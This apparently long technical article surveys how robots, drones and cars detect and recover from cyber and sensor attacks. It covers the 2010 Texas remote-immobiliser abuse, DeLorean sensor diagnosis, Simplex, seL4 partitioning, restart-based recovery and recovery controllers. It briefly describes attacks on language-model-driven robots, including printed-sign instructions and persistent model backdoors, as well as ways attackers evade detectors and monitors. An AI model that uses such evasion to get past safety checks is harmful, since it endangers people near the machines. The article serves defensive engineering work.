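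These tests took place in simulation, and the attacker needed full access to the model's parameters, so they do not show that someone could freeze a real robot with only a printed picture. Still, a monitor that checks only for dangerous motion would miss a frozen robot, which looks as though it has finished its task or is on standby. Monitoring for a lack of progress could catch this, but it can cost more than it saves. In *RESCUE*, a monitor that counted how long the arm had gone without moving much, tuned to interrupt about 5% of successful attempts, made each completed task more expensive than never intervening.

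#### The Texas cars, 2010

Attackers can stop a robot without triggering an alarm if it already accepts remote stop commands. In 2010, an attacker exploited a similar feature at Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin. The dealership had fitted its cars with a device that could block the ignition or sound the horn if the buyer fell behind on payments. Dealers sent the commands through a website, which relayed them over a pager network, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

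In February and March 2010, more than 100 owners found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010), an Associated Press report, says that several owners described being stranded at home or at work and having to call tow trucks. The dealership first thought the cars had mechanical faults. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man whom the dealership had laid off, and charged him with breaching computer security.

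The dealership had closed his account when he left, but he allegedly used a colleague's. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a *Wired* report that he first looked up individual customers, then found a list of all 1,100 with the device and went through it alphabetically. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords.

Nobody was hurt in these accounts, partly because of a limit in the device. It could keep a car from starting but could not stop a car that someone was driving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Disgruntled employee hacks Webtech Plus, remotely disables 100+ cars*. A robotaxi fleet that accepts a remote command to stop in traffic lacks this protection, so the same password would be much more dangerous there.

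### Defences and what they cost

If a second, independent check cleared 95% of the fleet's false alarms and kept the real one, about 912 false alarms a year would remain. About one alarm in 913 would then be real, which is just above the motorway car's threshold for stopping. The check has to use different evidence from the original alarm, such as camera images to test a GPS position. It also takes time, and any attack it wrongly clears goes unanswered. Diagnosis methods such as DeLorean, covered in the next section, go further by trying to identify the sensors under attack.

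Recent evidence suggests that an extra check can greatly reduce false alarms. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) reports tests on drone swarms controlled by language models. Adding a guard to one check reduced its false-positive rate from 3.44% to 0.11% of time slots. For all the checks together, the rate fell from 4.56% to 1.22%, and the system still rejected every falsified slot in the attack concerned. But if each slot lasted one second, a rate of 1.22% would mean about 44 false alarms an hour, so the drones would need to see several suspicious slots before doing anything drastic.

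A robot can check that a remote stop command comes from someone with permission to send it. This would have blocked most of the attacks that Bonaci and colleagues demonstrated on the Raven II. In their tests on an ordinary desktop computer, encrypting the robot's data used about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory and put no noticeable extra load on the processor. They warn that encrypting live video may slow it too much, and propose authenticating every message as the minimum.

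A lost key or an expired certificate could block a genuine stop, so a robot that uses authentication still needs a physical button that works without a password. An attacker could press that button too, but only from beside the robot. Authentication also doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid login, as in Texas, or who deceives the robot's sensors, as in the drone experiments. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, a server turns a language model's plan into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link. Authenticating that link would confirm that the commands came from the server, but commands based on a deceived model's harmful plan would pass the same check.

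A robot can also respond to a bad command without stopping. The Raven II could have discarded the out-of-range commands and kept following the surgeon's valid ones, if it could tell them apart. Feng and colleagues call for monitors and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while a robot is working. An attacker gains much less when the robot blocks one command than when it halts, but a robot that keeps discarding commands should eventually alert its operator.

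**Limits on fleet-wide commands.** The Texas dealership probably never needed to disable more than a few cars in a day. If the system had capped the number at five a day, disabling all 1,100 would have taken 220 days, and someone would have noticed long before then. For the invented robotaxi fleet, a limit of 25 cars every ten minutes would leave time to spot and cancel a malicious command.

The limit becomes a problem if a genuine emergency requires the whole fleet to stop. Stopping all 2,500 cars at that rate would take almost 17 hours, which is far too slow if a faulty update has affected the brakes. Requiring two people to approve any command that exceeds the limit would be a reasonable compromise. The command should tell the cars to park at the next suitable place, since even an authorised mass stop could leave hundreds in fast lanes.

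A limit on server commands doesn't stop an attack that spreads directly between robots. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an advertisement by the security company VicOne in The Robot Report, describes Bluetooth flaws that researchers disclosed in 2025. A compromised robot could use them to attack nearby robots and potentially affect a whole fleet. VicOne sensibly recommends containing the affected part without stopping every robot, but the article gives no test results and the company sells products for this purpose.

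## Isolating the compromised part and handing control to a trusted one

To contain one part of a robot while the rest keeps working, the software has to identify the compromised part. An alarm alone often doesn't do this, and if the software removes the wrong sensor from a drone's control loop, the drone loses a good sensor and keeps using the compromised one.

### How DeLorean finds deceived sensors

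DeLorean is a method that Dash and colleagues built for drones and small ground vehicles. It works as follows:

1. In normal operation, the software records the vehicle's estimated state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. When a window ends without an alarm, the software deletes the one before it.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, the software discards the current window, which may contain false data, and keeps the previous one.
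3. For each quantity in the state, such as height or tilt, the software computes two recent errors, *e*ₜ = |*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁| and *e*ₜ₋₁ = |*x*ₜ₋₂ − *x*ₜ₋₃|, and compares both with a limit *δ*.
4. A factor graph converts the errors into a probability that an attacker is falsifying that quantity.
5. If the probability is above one half, the software removes the sensor that supplies the quantity. False tilt and rotation rates, for example, point to the gyroscope.
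6. The software rebuilds the state. It uses the remaining sensors where it can, and for the missing quantities it starts from the last trusted record and calculates forward with a model of how the vehicle moves.
7. A recovery controller steers by the rebuilt state until the detector's alarm ends.

A factor graph splits one large probability calculation into small ones that each involve only a few variables. Here each small calculation links the two errors in one quantity to a label, benign or malicious. In effect, the software flags a quantity only when both errors exceed *δ*, so a single jump, such as one caused by a change of flight mode, doesn't trigger a flag.

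The limit *δ* is the median error plus three standard deviations, measured over 15 to 25 trips without an attack. On one drone it was 5.2 metres for GPS height. A spoofer who shifts the height by a few centimetres at a time could stay below that limit, even if the detector eventually picks up the accumulated drift. In simulated tests of such slow or irregular attacks, the drone recovered even though the stored record was up to 3.28 metres off. The tests did not measure whether the diagnosis identified the right sensor.

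### How accurate the diagnosis is

DeLorean identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases on average, according to the detailed results in the paper by Dash and colleagues, though the paper's introduction gives 96%. It was right every time when the attacker deceived one or two types of sensor, and 90% of the time for three or four. Three simpler methods, which flag a sensor when its reading differs greatly from a prediction, averaged 56% to 62.5%.

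The diagnosis also had a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 15% to 20% for the simpler methods. Dash and colleagues describe this as four times fewer needless recoveries. But each method was tested on only 20 simulated flights, in a light wind and without an attack, so 5% is one flight. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. The rate on four real vehicles was 2% to 6%, which makes the low figure more credible.

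A needless recovery can delay the robot even if nothing crashes. Needless recoveries lengthened trips by more than 10% on average with the simpler methods, compared with about 1% with DeLorean.

### Why removing every sensor is worse

An easier response is to ignore every sensor after an alarm and steer using only the stored record and the model. Dash and colleagues tried this on a drone that was supposed to climb to 10 metres, and falsified its GPS and accelerometer readings during the climb. Without sensor readings to correct it, the software's height estimate stayed below 10 metres, so it kept commanding the drone to climb, and the drone reached 18 metres. In a second attack, during landing, the drone took about 20 seconds longer to come down and landed 15 metres from its target.

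With DeLorean, the same kind of drone strayed at most 1.5 metres from its path during the first attack and landed at its destination. It kept using its barometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, so it could still measure its height.

The advantage shrinks as the attacker deceives more sensors. These are the results of simulated trips, where success means finishing within 10 metres of the destination without a crash or a stall:

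| Types of sensor attacked | Success, all sensors removed | Success, DeLorean | Extra trip time, all removed | Extra trip time, DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

On the real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in 92.5% of trips on average, and no vehicle crashed. The failed trips ended an average of 15.6 metres from the target. Even a successful trip may end 10 metres from its target, which could put the vehicle on the other side of a road.

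Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues also found that a drone recovers better if it keeps using the sensors that the attacker hasn't reached, but only slightly better in their tests. Their method for flying without any sensors already outperformed the older ones they compared it with, so there was less room for improvement. The next section covers how a robot controls its motion after losing a sensor.

DeLorean relies on the autopilot's software, the detector, the stored record and the model of the vehicle. Dash and colleagues exclude attacks on software and assume that the trip starts without an attack and the route has no obstacles. They imitated the attacks by adding false values to the readings in software, so the results don't show how a real transmitter or loudspeaker would affect the sensors.

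An attacker could also exploit the diagnosis itself. For example, disturbing the compass with a magnet could make the software exclude the compass shortly before a GPS attack, leaving less evidence to expose the false position. The software should therefore exclude as few sensors as possible and keep recording the readings of those it excludes.

### When the compromised part is a wheel

Isolating a compromised actuator is harder than ignoring a compromised sensor, because the actuator can still move the robot. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) discusses a hypothetical robot with four independently driven wheels, in which an attacker makes one wheel spin too fast. The robot could speed up the opposite wheel to stay on course while it isolates and cleans the compromised wheel's controller. If that doesn't work, it could stop the other three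 wheels so that it spins in place instead of running into someone.

Spinning in place is safe only if the robot isn't holding out an arm and nobody is beside it. A separate power switch for each wheel would be better, as with a drone's motors.

Giaretta and Loutfi also recommend cutting the compromised device off from the others, because an attacker who has taken over one controller can use it to reach the next. They didn't build the robot. Their plan needs software that already knows what each part does and which parts the robot can do without.

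### The Simplex architecture

If the attacker controls the software that reads the sensors, choosing the right sensors doesn't help, and the robot needs a second controller that the attacker can't reach. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001, a complex controller carries out the mission, while a simple one, small enough for engineers to verify, only keeps the machine safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one brings the machine too close to danger.

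The switch has to happen while an accident can still be avoided. Suppose a drone is 5 metres up, sinking at 6 metres a second, and can slow its descent by 3 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 6 metres to stop, so it will hit the ground whichever controller takes over. Engineers therefore distinguish admissible states, where no safety limit has been broken yet, from the smaller set of recoverable states, where the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.

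*Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes one way to find the recoverable states. Engineers approximate the machine by *ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is its state and *u* the command to its motors. An optimisation program then finds a simple controller, *u* = *Kx*, and a matrix *P* such that *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* keeps falling while that controller runs. The program also ensures that every state with *V* below 1 is admissible and within the motors' limits. A machine that starts in one of these states stays within the set as long as the simple controller runs.

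The decision module then only has to compute one number, which makes it easier to verify than the complex controller. But the guarantee holds only for the approximate model, so a drone carrying a heavier parcel than the model assumes may be impossible to recover while *V* is still below 1.

Engineers often use Simplex to protect against faults, but attacks are harder to handle. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) notes that such designs assume the simple controller is free of faults and attacks and the decision module is trustworthy. An attacker who has taken over the complex controller will try to overwrite both, so the simple controller and decision module need a separate processor or protected memory. Switching controllers is useless if the complex one can still send commands directly to the motors, so the wiring must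 prevent this.

The decision module also depends on its sensors, and false readings could keep it from switching in time or make it switch for no reason. An intruder in the complex controller could also repeatedly push the machine towards the limit, so that the simple controller keeps taking over and the robot never finishes its job, though this is still much better than a crash.

### Partitioning and the HACMS helicopter

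Many robots run all their software on one computer, so a flaw in a drone's camera software can expose its flight controls. Partitioning divides the computer into compartments. A kernel, the small program at the core of the operating system, controls which memory, devices and messages each compartment can use. If an attacker takes over one compartment, the kernel can stop or restart it while the others keep running.

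DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this kind of isolation in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers ran its mission software in separate partitions on seL4, a kernel whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. A team of professional attackers started with access to one partition and tried but failed to reach the systems that flew the helicopter.

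This was a demanding test because the attackers started inside the computer, but they had limited time, so it does not prove that there was no way out. The proof covers the kernel but not the hardware or the engineers' rules about which partitions may exchange messages. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in software-controlled machines, includes HACMS and lists mismatches between formal models and the actual firmware among the field's main gaps.

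Partitions don't stop false data from passing through a permitted channel. If the flight software uses the camera to find a landing place, an intruder in the camera partition can send it a fake picture of an empty field. The flight software should therefore treat data from a less trusted partition as possibly false and check it against other evidence.

### Restarting from a clean copy

A restart removes malicious code from a computer's working memory. The obvious objection is that a machine in motion can't wait for its computer to start up. Abdi and colleagues answer that a machine has inertia, so even an attacker with full control of the motors needs time to push it into danger. Their method restarts the computer before that time runs out, whether or not anyone has detected an attack:

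1. A separate timer triggers the restart through a pin on the circuit board.
2. The computer loads its original software from read-only memory and keeps its network and debugging connections closed, so an outside attacker can't interfere.
3. A simple safety controller steadies the machine. Meanwhile, another program calculates the safety window *λ*, the longest time for which the machine would stay recoverable whatever commands the motors received.
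4. The program sets the timer for the next restart. The timer accepts only one setting per cycle, so an attacker can't postpone it later.
5. The computer opens its connections and starts the normal controller.

If a restart takes time *T*, the next restart must begin no later than *λ* − *T* after the calculation starts. If the window is too short, the safety controller keeps control and moves the machine further from danger until the window is long enough.

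Abdi and colleagues tried this on a laboratory helicopter, a two-fan model on a stand, and on a simulated warehouse heating system. The comparison shows how much depends on the speed of the machine:

| | Model helicopter | Warehouse heating |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Restart time | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
| Longest time to the next restart | 0.84 s | About 1 hour 44 minutes |
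| Average share of time the normal controller runs | 51.2% | 99.9% |

The restart is negligible for the warehouse, but it takes up almost a third of even the helicopter's longest window.

A similar calculation for the delivery drone hovering at 30 metres gives an even shorter window, assuming its motors can lift twice its weight and there is no air drag. If an attacker stops the motors for *t* seconds, the drone falls ½*gt*² and needs the same distance again to stop, so it must regain control within √(*h*/*g*), or 1.75 seconds. A worse attack turns the drone upside down and runs the motors at full power. Even if flipping and righting the drone takes no time, it falls 1.5*gt*² during the attack and another 4.5*gt*² while it brakes, so the limit is √(*h*/(6*g*)), or about 0.7 seconds.

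The attacker's last command keeps acting on the motors during the restart, so the 0.39 seconds count towards that limit. The normal controller can then run for about 0.3 seconds at a time. Below about 9 metres, the drone would hit the ground before it could recover, so this kind of restart can't protect it just after take-off or just before landing.

#### Tests under attack

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes three attacks on the model helicopter. The first stopped its control program, the second fed the program false sensor values, and the third, the most severe, switched off the fans as soon as the computer opened its connections after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but under the third attack it made no progress along its path because the safety controller spent all its time undoing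 the damage. A real drone in that position would stay up only until its battery ran low.

Restarting doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in, so the same attack may work again a moment later. The design in the 2017 paper therefore also changes the order in which the computer creates and runs its tasks after each restart, which makes a prepared attack less reliable. *YOLO* similarly resets the machine every few seconds and varies the software each time.

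Frequent restarts can help the attacker if engineers choose a fixed interval without calculating a safety window. Restarting every 20 seconds stops an attack that needs a full minute. But suppose another attack has a 10% chance of causing damage within 20 seconds and otherwise fails for good. If each restart gives the attacker a fresh attempt, the probability of damage rises to 65% after ten intervals. In general, if the probability of damage in each interval is *p*, the probability after *n* intervals is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

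#### Faster switches and deliberate crashes

Abdi and colleagues' 2018 version can avoid most restarts by using TrustZone, a feature of some ARM processors that separates a secure area from the rest of the computer. The safety controller runs in the secure area, and switching to it takes less than 12 microseconds. On the model helicopter, the normal controller ran 85.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% under the restart method. The gain is probably larger than this, because only the TrustZone average includes states so close to danger that the restart method couldn't run the normal controller at all.

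The disadvantage is that malicious code stays in the ordinary area until something removes it. The prototype restarts at random, with a 0.1% chance at each secure interval. If the intervals are about 1.2 seconds apart, it restarts about every 20 minutes on average, so the code could remain for longer than many delivery flights last.

Another approach restarts the controller only after a crash, so it misses a careful attacker who keeps the program running. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) describes BFT++, which addresses this by making the main controllers likely to crash when someone exploits them. A backup controller receives the same inputs after a delay. When the main controllers crash, the system discards the inputs still waiting for the backup, including the malicious one, and restores the main controllers from the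 backup. Recovery is quick, but the robot needs several controllers, and an attack that doesn't cause a crash goes unnoticed.

### What has to stay trusted

The restart method's trusted base consists of the read-only copy of the software, the timer and the short period when all connections are closed. Abdi and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't touch the machine or spoof its sensors from outside. DeLorean assumes nearly the opposite, that sensor readings may be false but the software is sound. The two methods could therefore complement each other, but an attacker who spoofs GPS and controls the autopilot breaks the assumptions of both.

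Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Work-in-Progress* that existing restart methods can't stop an attacker who changes the stored operating system or application code so that the attack survives a reboot. They propose secure boot, in which the computer checks its software before running it.

Abdi and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring physical access to change the stored copy. This is reasonable for one machine but expensive for a fleet. If a technician needs half an hour per car, fixing a flaw in 2,500 robotaxis takes 1,250 hours of work, and the flaw returns each time an unfixed car restarts. Secure boot can allow remote updates, but whoever holds the signing key then becomes part of the trusted base. A later section covers what a robot can do when an attacker has reached the trusted base.

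### Robots driven by large AI models

A robot that runs on a large AI model fits the Simplex design well in one respect, because the model is the complex controller that nobody can fully verify, and a conventional controller with fixed limits on speed, force and location can take over from it. Bulusu lists the lack of stability guarantees for learned controllers among the field's main gaps. Simplex partly fills this gap because the guarantee comes from the conventional controller.

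But a harmful action can stay within all those limits. To stop a movement like the one in the Binghamton backdoor test, the switch would also need the hand's position from a sensor whose data doesn't pass through the language model.

Restarting has the same limitation. It can clear a malicious instruction from a model's memory, but the printed sign that gave the instruction may still be in front of the camera. It doesn't remove a backdoor in the model itself, because the reloaded copy contains the backdoor too. Abdi and colleagues assume that the original software isn't malicious, but a company that downloads a model from someone else may have no good way to check this.

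The untested proposal by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues for choosing landing sites uses an AI model to help with recovery after the switch. Existing recovery controllers need a target chosen before the flight, which may no longer be safe. In the proposal, a language model uses sensor data and information about the surroundings to output the numbers that define a new target, such as a height between 20 and 25 metres. Because the model might choose a dangerous or unreachable target, a separate verifier has to approve it before a conventional controller steers there.

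This division of work is sensible, but verification would be difficult. The verifier can calculate whether the drone has enough battery and thrust to reach a roof, but it needs the camera to confirm that the roof is empty, and the attacker may have altered the images. The researchers plan to make the model harder to deceive by hiding different parts of its input, running it on each version and combining the answers. They also want a model with fewer than 200 million parameters, small enough to respond quickly on board.

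### When to readmit an isolated part

A robot may need the part it has isolated, especially if that part is its only source of position data. DeLorean leaves recovery mode when the detector's alarm ends. An attacker could exploit this by pausing the attack until the software starts using the sensor again, then resuming it. Researchers exploited a similar weakness to steer drones that accepted any new GPS signal.

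One safer rule would be to readmit a sensor only after its readings have matched those of the other sensors for longer than an attack can stay hidden. In the DeLorean tests, slow attacks on GPS went undetected for up to about 18 seconds, so requiring a minute of matching readings would leave some margin.

This rule is harder to apply to GPS, because the position estimate drifts while the receiver is excluded. If the estimated speed is wrong by half a metre a second, the position estimate is 30 metres off after a minute, and an accurate GPS reading will look false. The software should therefore first compare changes in the GPS position with another measurement, such as the camera's estimate of speed, or check the position against a landmark.

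Simplex has a similar problem with the complex controller. If the decision module returns control to it as soon as the machine is just inside the recoverable region, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The module could instead switch to the simple controller when *V* reaches 0.8 and switch back only when *V* is below 0.3. This prevents the rapid switching but doesn't establish whether the attacker has left. Abdi and colleagues' restart method readmits the normal controller every cycle without establishing this either, and relies on the next restart to limit the damage.

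After a restart, the robot could open only the connections it needs. The connection the attacker probably used could stay closed until someone has fixed the flaw. If that connection is the operator's link, the robot has to finish or abandon its trip without the operator. Before an actuator carries any load again, it should pass a test while the robot is stationary and nobody is near it.

According to Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, the problems that an AI recovery planner still has to solve include deciding whether the attack has stopped, when to return to the normal controller and when to ask a person for help. In the meantime, a robot could limit how many times it readmits a part. For example, a part removed twice on the same trip would stay out until a technician has inspected it. The robot would then lose the part for the rest of the trip after two false alarms, which matters little for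 one of three gyroscopes but a great deal for a drone's only GPS receiver.

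## Steering to safety with unreliable sensors

A drone that has stopped using its GPS receiver can't fly to a landing site until it has another way to estimate its position. It also needs a controller that works with a poor estimate, and a site large enough to allow for the error.

### Replacing a missing sensor

One replacement is a virtual sensor, software that calculates what the real sensor should be reading. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, fitted a mathematical model to records of a vehicle's ordinary trips. The model takes the autopilot's target state and predicts how the vehicle will respond. Simple formulas then turn the prediction into sensor readings. For example, the predicted height gives an air pressure for the barometer, and changes in the predicted speed give an acceleration.

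The virtual sensors run alongside the real ones. On the 3DR Solo, a commercial quadcopter, the software resets the model to the real readings every 0.575 seconds so that small errors don't build up. If a real sensor's readings differ too much from its virtual counterpart's within that time, the software switches to the virtual one. The software also uses the average error in the previous interval as an estimate of the wind, which seldom changes much in half a second.

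A virtual gyroscope kept the 3DR Solo drone hovering when Choi and colleagues falsified the readings of all three of its real gyroscopes. Without it, the same attack flipped and crashed the drone. Many drones carry three gyroscopes and take a majority vote, which fails once an attacker falsifies two of the readings. A virtual gyroscope doesn't depend on how many real ones are still accurate.

Resetting the model to the actual sensor readings also copies small errors introduced by an attacker into the model. In one test, the researchers shifted a small rover's GPS reading by about a metre, and the rover slowly drifted to the right. The software detected the attack only when the rover made a sharp turn that the hypothetical attacker had not predicted. It then stopped the drift but could not undo the error that had already built up.

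Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, avoid this by starting from an older record. Their software holds each new state in a buffer for as long as the detector might need to notice an attack. If no alarm sounds in that time, the software stores the state as trusted. After an alarm, it takes the last trusted state and rolls it forward to the present, using a model of the machine and the commands it has sent since then:

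*x̂*(*k*) = *A*ᴺ *x̄*(*k* − *N*) + Σ *A*ⁱ⁻¹ *B u*(*k* − *i*), with *i* running from 1 to *N*

Here *x̄*(*k* − *N*) is the trusted state from *N* steps ago, *u* is the command at each step, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe how the state changes by itself and in response to commands. Suppose a car's last trusted record, from one second ago, gives a speed of 20 m/s, and the car has braked at 2 m/s² since. The equation then gives a present speed of 18 m/s and a position 19 metres further on.

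The method needs a secure store for the records, and it assumes the attacker hasn't compromised the actuators. Kong and colleagues tested it on a small vehicle with a separate motor for each front wheel. When they falsified the left wheel's speed reading, the controller slowed that wheel until it stopped, and the vehicle kept turning. With roll-forward, the vehicle went nearly straight again about a second after the attack began, though it slowly drifted off course.

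A robot rarely loses every sensor, so the best estimate usually combines a prediction with real readings. Kong and colleagues use the prediction only for quantities that depend on a compromised sensor and measure the rest. DeLorean uses its stored records the same way. When all three of a drone's gyroscopes were under attack, Choi and colleagues found that recovery lasted only about three seconds with prediction alone. It lasted longer once the software also estimated the drone's tilt from its accelerometers and magnetometers.

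Both methods need a model of how the robot moves. *Recovery-by-Learning* is for machines without such a model. A neural network learns from past data how the sensors relate to each other. After an alarm, it estimates the state from those relationships and the stored data.

### How fast the estimate drifts

Without a position reading, a small error in acceleration becomes a large error in position. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the speed estimate is off by 0.05*t* m/s after *t* seconds, and the position estimate is off by ½ × 0.05 × *t*² metres. That is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after 60 seconds. A drone in a corridor that extends 10 metres to each side may leave it after 20 seconds.

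A bias of that size is easy to get. A tilted accelerometer measures part of gravity, which the software has to subtract. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 0.3 degrees, the subtraction leaves an error of about 0.05 m/s², even with a perfect accelerometer.

The position drifts much more slowly if the drone can still measure its speed, for example by tracking the ground with a camera. The errors in this table are assumptions:

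| What the drone can still measure | Error in the measurement | Position error after 10 s | After 60 s | Time until it may leave the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.05 m/s² | 2.5 m | 90 m | 20 s |
| Speed | 0.1 m/s | 1 m | 6 m | 100 s |
| Position, from a landmark | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | No limit while the landmark is in view |

When software has to remove a sensor, it is therefore much more important to keep a reliable speed or position sensor than another accelerometer.

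A prediction from the model alone also drifts, but for different reasons. If the drone is 1% lighter than the model assumes, the thrust meant to hold its height accelerates it upward at about 0.1 m/s², and it rises about 5 metres in 10 seconds. Bulusu lists payload changes and a draining battery among the things that alter how a drone responds to commands. A delivery drone gets lighter when it drops its parcel, so its model has to be updated then.

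In Choi and colleagues' simulations, the vehicle stayed stable on virtual sensors for at least 10 seconds in light or moderate wind, and for much less time in winds above 20 miles an hour (9 metres a second). They consider 10 seconds long enough for an emergency response, citing studies in which drivers took three to seven seconds to resume control of a highly automated car. It may be too short for a drone without a pilot, which needs 30 seconds to land gently from 30 metres.

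Slow detection uses up part of the time available for recovery. If the last trusted record is 15 seconds old and the drone has only its accelerometer to track its movement since then, its position estimate may already be off by 5.6 metres when recovery begins. Kong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the error and stop using the prediction to steer when that limit exceeds what the machine can tolerate. They would then reset the sensor, possibly with the machine paused. A drone cannot pause this way in flight, so it has to be on the ground by then.

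### The recovery deadline

The recovery deadline is the latest moment at which recovery can start and still keep the robot out of unsafe states. It comes well before an accident would happen, because the recovery controller needs time and space to work.

Suppose a drone is hovering 40 metres from a wall when false position readings make it accelerate towards the wall at 2 m/s². After *t* seconds, it has moved *t*² metres and is travelling at 2*t* metres a second, so it would hit the wall after 6.3 seconds. If it can brake at 4 m/s², it needs another (2*t*)²/(2 × 4) = *t*²/2 metres to stop. The total distance is 1.5*t*² metres, so the drone has to start braking within about 5.2 seconds to stop before the wall. If the detector takes three seconds to raise the alarm, about two seconds are left to find the compromised sensor, reconstruct the drone's state and plan a route.

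The software doesn't know the drone's exact position or the next gust of wind, so it has to allow for every possibility. Reachability analysis does this by calculating the set of all states that the robot could be in at each future moment. For a linear model, one step of the calculation is

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *AX*ₖ ⊕ *BU* ⊕ *W*

where *X*ₖ is the set of possible states now, *U* is the set of commands that the robot might receive, and *W* covers wind and errors in the model. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The software repeats the step until the set contains a state from which the recovery controller could no longer avoid the wall. The deadline is the last step before that.

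In the example, the drone might be 3 metres closer to the wall than estimated, and wind might add 0.5 m/s² towards the wall. In that case, the drone accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and brakes at only 3.5 m/s², so the deadline falls to about 4.2 seconds. Overestimating the uncertainty makes the deadline too early, which is safe but forces the detector to react sooner than necessary.

CySER's *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025), the slides from a seminar at Washington State University, equates late recovery with no recovery. It lists detection guided by the needs of recovery as future work. One way to do this would be to make the detector more sensitive when there is less time to recover. A drone beside a wall would then react to weak evidence, while one over an empty field would wait for stronger evidence, which would reduce false alarms.

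### Controllers that bring the robot to a target

Once the software has an estimate and a deadline, it needs to calculate the commands. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that discards the data the attacker may have falsified, estimates the current state and predicts which states the robot could reach. The method then looks for commands that bring the robot to a target without passing through an unsafe state.

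To find the commands in time, Zhang and colleagues approximate the robot's behaviour with a linear model and use linear programming, a fast method for problems whose goal and limits are linear. Their guarantee that the commands will work on the real machine holds only if its behaviour differs from the linear model by no more than a fixed amount. A damaged propeller or a strong gust could push the difference beyond that amount. They compared the method with earlier work on five models of machines, using altered, delayed and replayed sensor readings.

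Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, turned to a standard tool of control engineering. A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, chooses the commands *u* that minimise the sum over time of

*x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*

where *x* is the distance from the target state. The matrix *Q* sets how much that distance matters, and *R* sets how much large commands matter. For a linear model, the solution is simply *u* = −*Kx*, with a matrix *K* that the software can calculate in advance.

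For example, suppose a drone is 10 metres too low, and its controller can change its height by *u* metres each second. If the distance and the command count equally, *K* is 0.62, and the drone corrects 62% of the remaining error every second. After five seconds it is 8 centimetres off. If the command counts ten times as much as the distance, *K* is 0.27, and the drone is about 2 metres off after five seconds. Gentle commands suit a drone with a weak battery or a fragile load, but they take longer to correct the error, which leaves less time before the deadline.

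A basic LQR cannot represent a wall or a motor's maximum thrust, so the software has to check the path separately. Linear programming can include such limits directly.

Neither a linear program nor a basic LQR calculates how likely the robot is to reach the target. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) introduced optimal probabilistic recovery, which accounts for that uncertainty.

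Suppose the target is a height between 20 and 25 metres, and the drone aims for the middle. If the height error has a standard deviation of 0.5√*t* metres after *t* seconds, a drone that arrives after 4 seconds has a 99% chance of being inside the range, compared with 68% for one that takes 25 seconds. Arriving sooner therefore helps even when the deadline is far away.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested optimal probabilistic recovery against an LQR method and a virtual-sensor method. They falsely raised the altitude in a drone's satellite position reading, so the drone began to descend. The probabilistic method returned it to a safe height sooner and closer to the centre of the target range. It also succeeded more often than the other two as the noise increased. Some of the researchers had developed the probabilistic method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

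### Keeping to the rules of the flight

A drone can avoid a crash and still end up somewhere dangerous. In *SpecGuard*, Dash and colleagues flew a simulated drone in a circle at 30 metres. It had to stay above 25 metres, inside a geofence and within 10 metres of its path. When they falsified its gyroscope readings, the drone began to dive. An earlier recovery method prevented the crash but let the drone sink to 15 metres and kept it there. After a GPS attack, the same method let the drone leave both its path and the geofence. These failures matter much less over an empty field than near trees and buildings, many of which are taller than 15 metres.

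SpecGuard is a recovery controller that learns to obey such rules. The researchers first write each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements that change over time. It uses G for a condition that must always hold, and F for one that must hold at some point within a time limit. These are four of the twelve rules in their tests:

| Rule | In signal temporal logic |
|---|---|
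| Keep away from obstacles | G(distance to obstacle > 5 m) |
| Stay near the planned path | G(deviation < 10 m) |
| Keep a minimum height | G(height > 10 m) |
| Reach a waypoint in time | F(distance to waypoint < 5 m), within a set period |

Engineers have to write the rules carefully. Taken literally, the minimum-height rule forbids landing, so it should apply only between take-off and descent.

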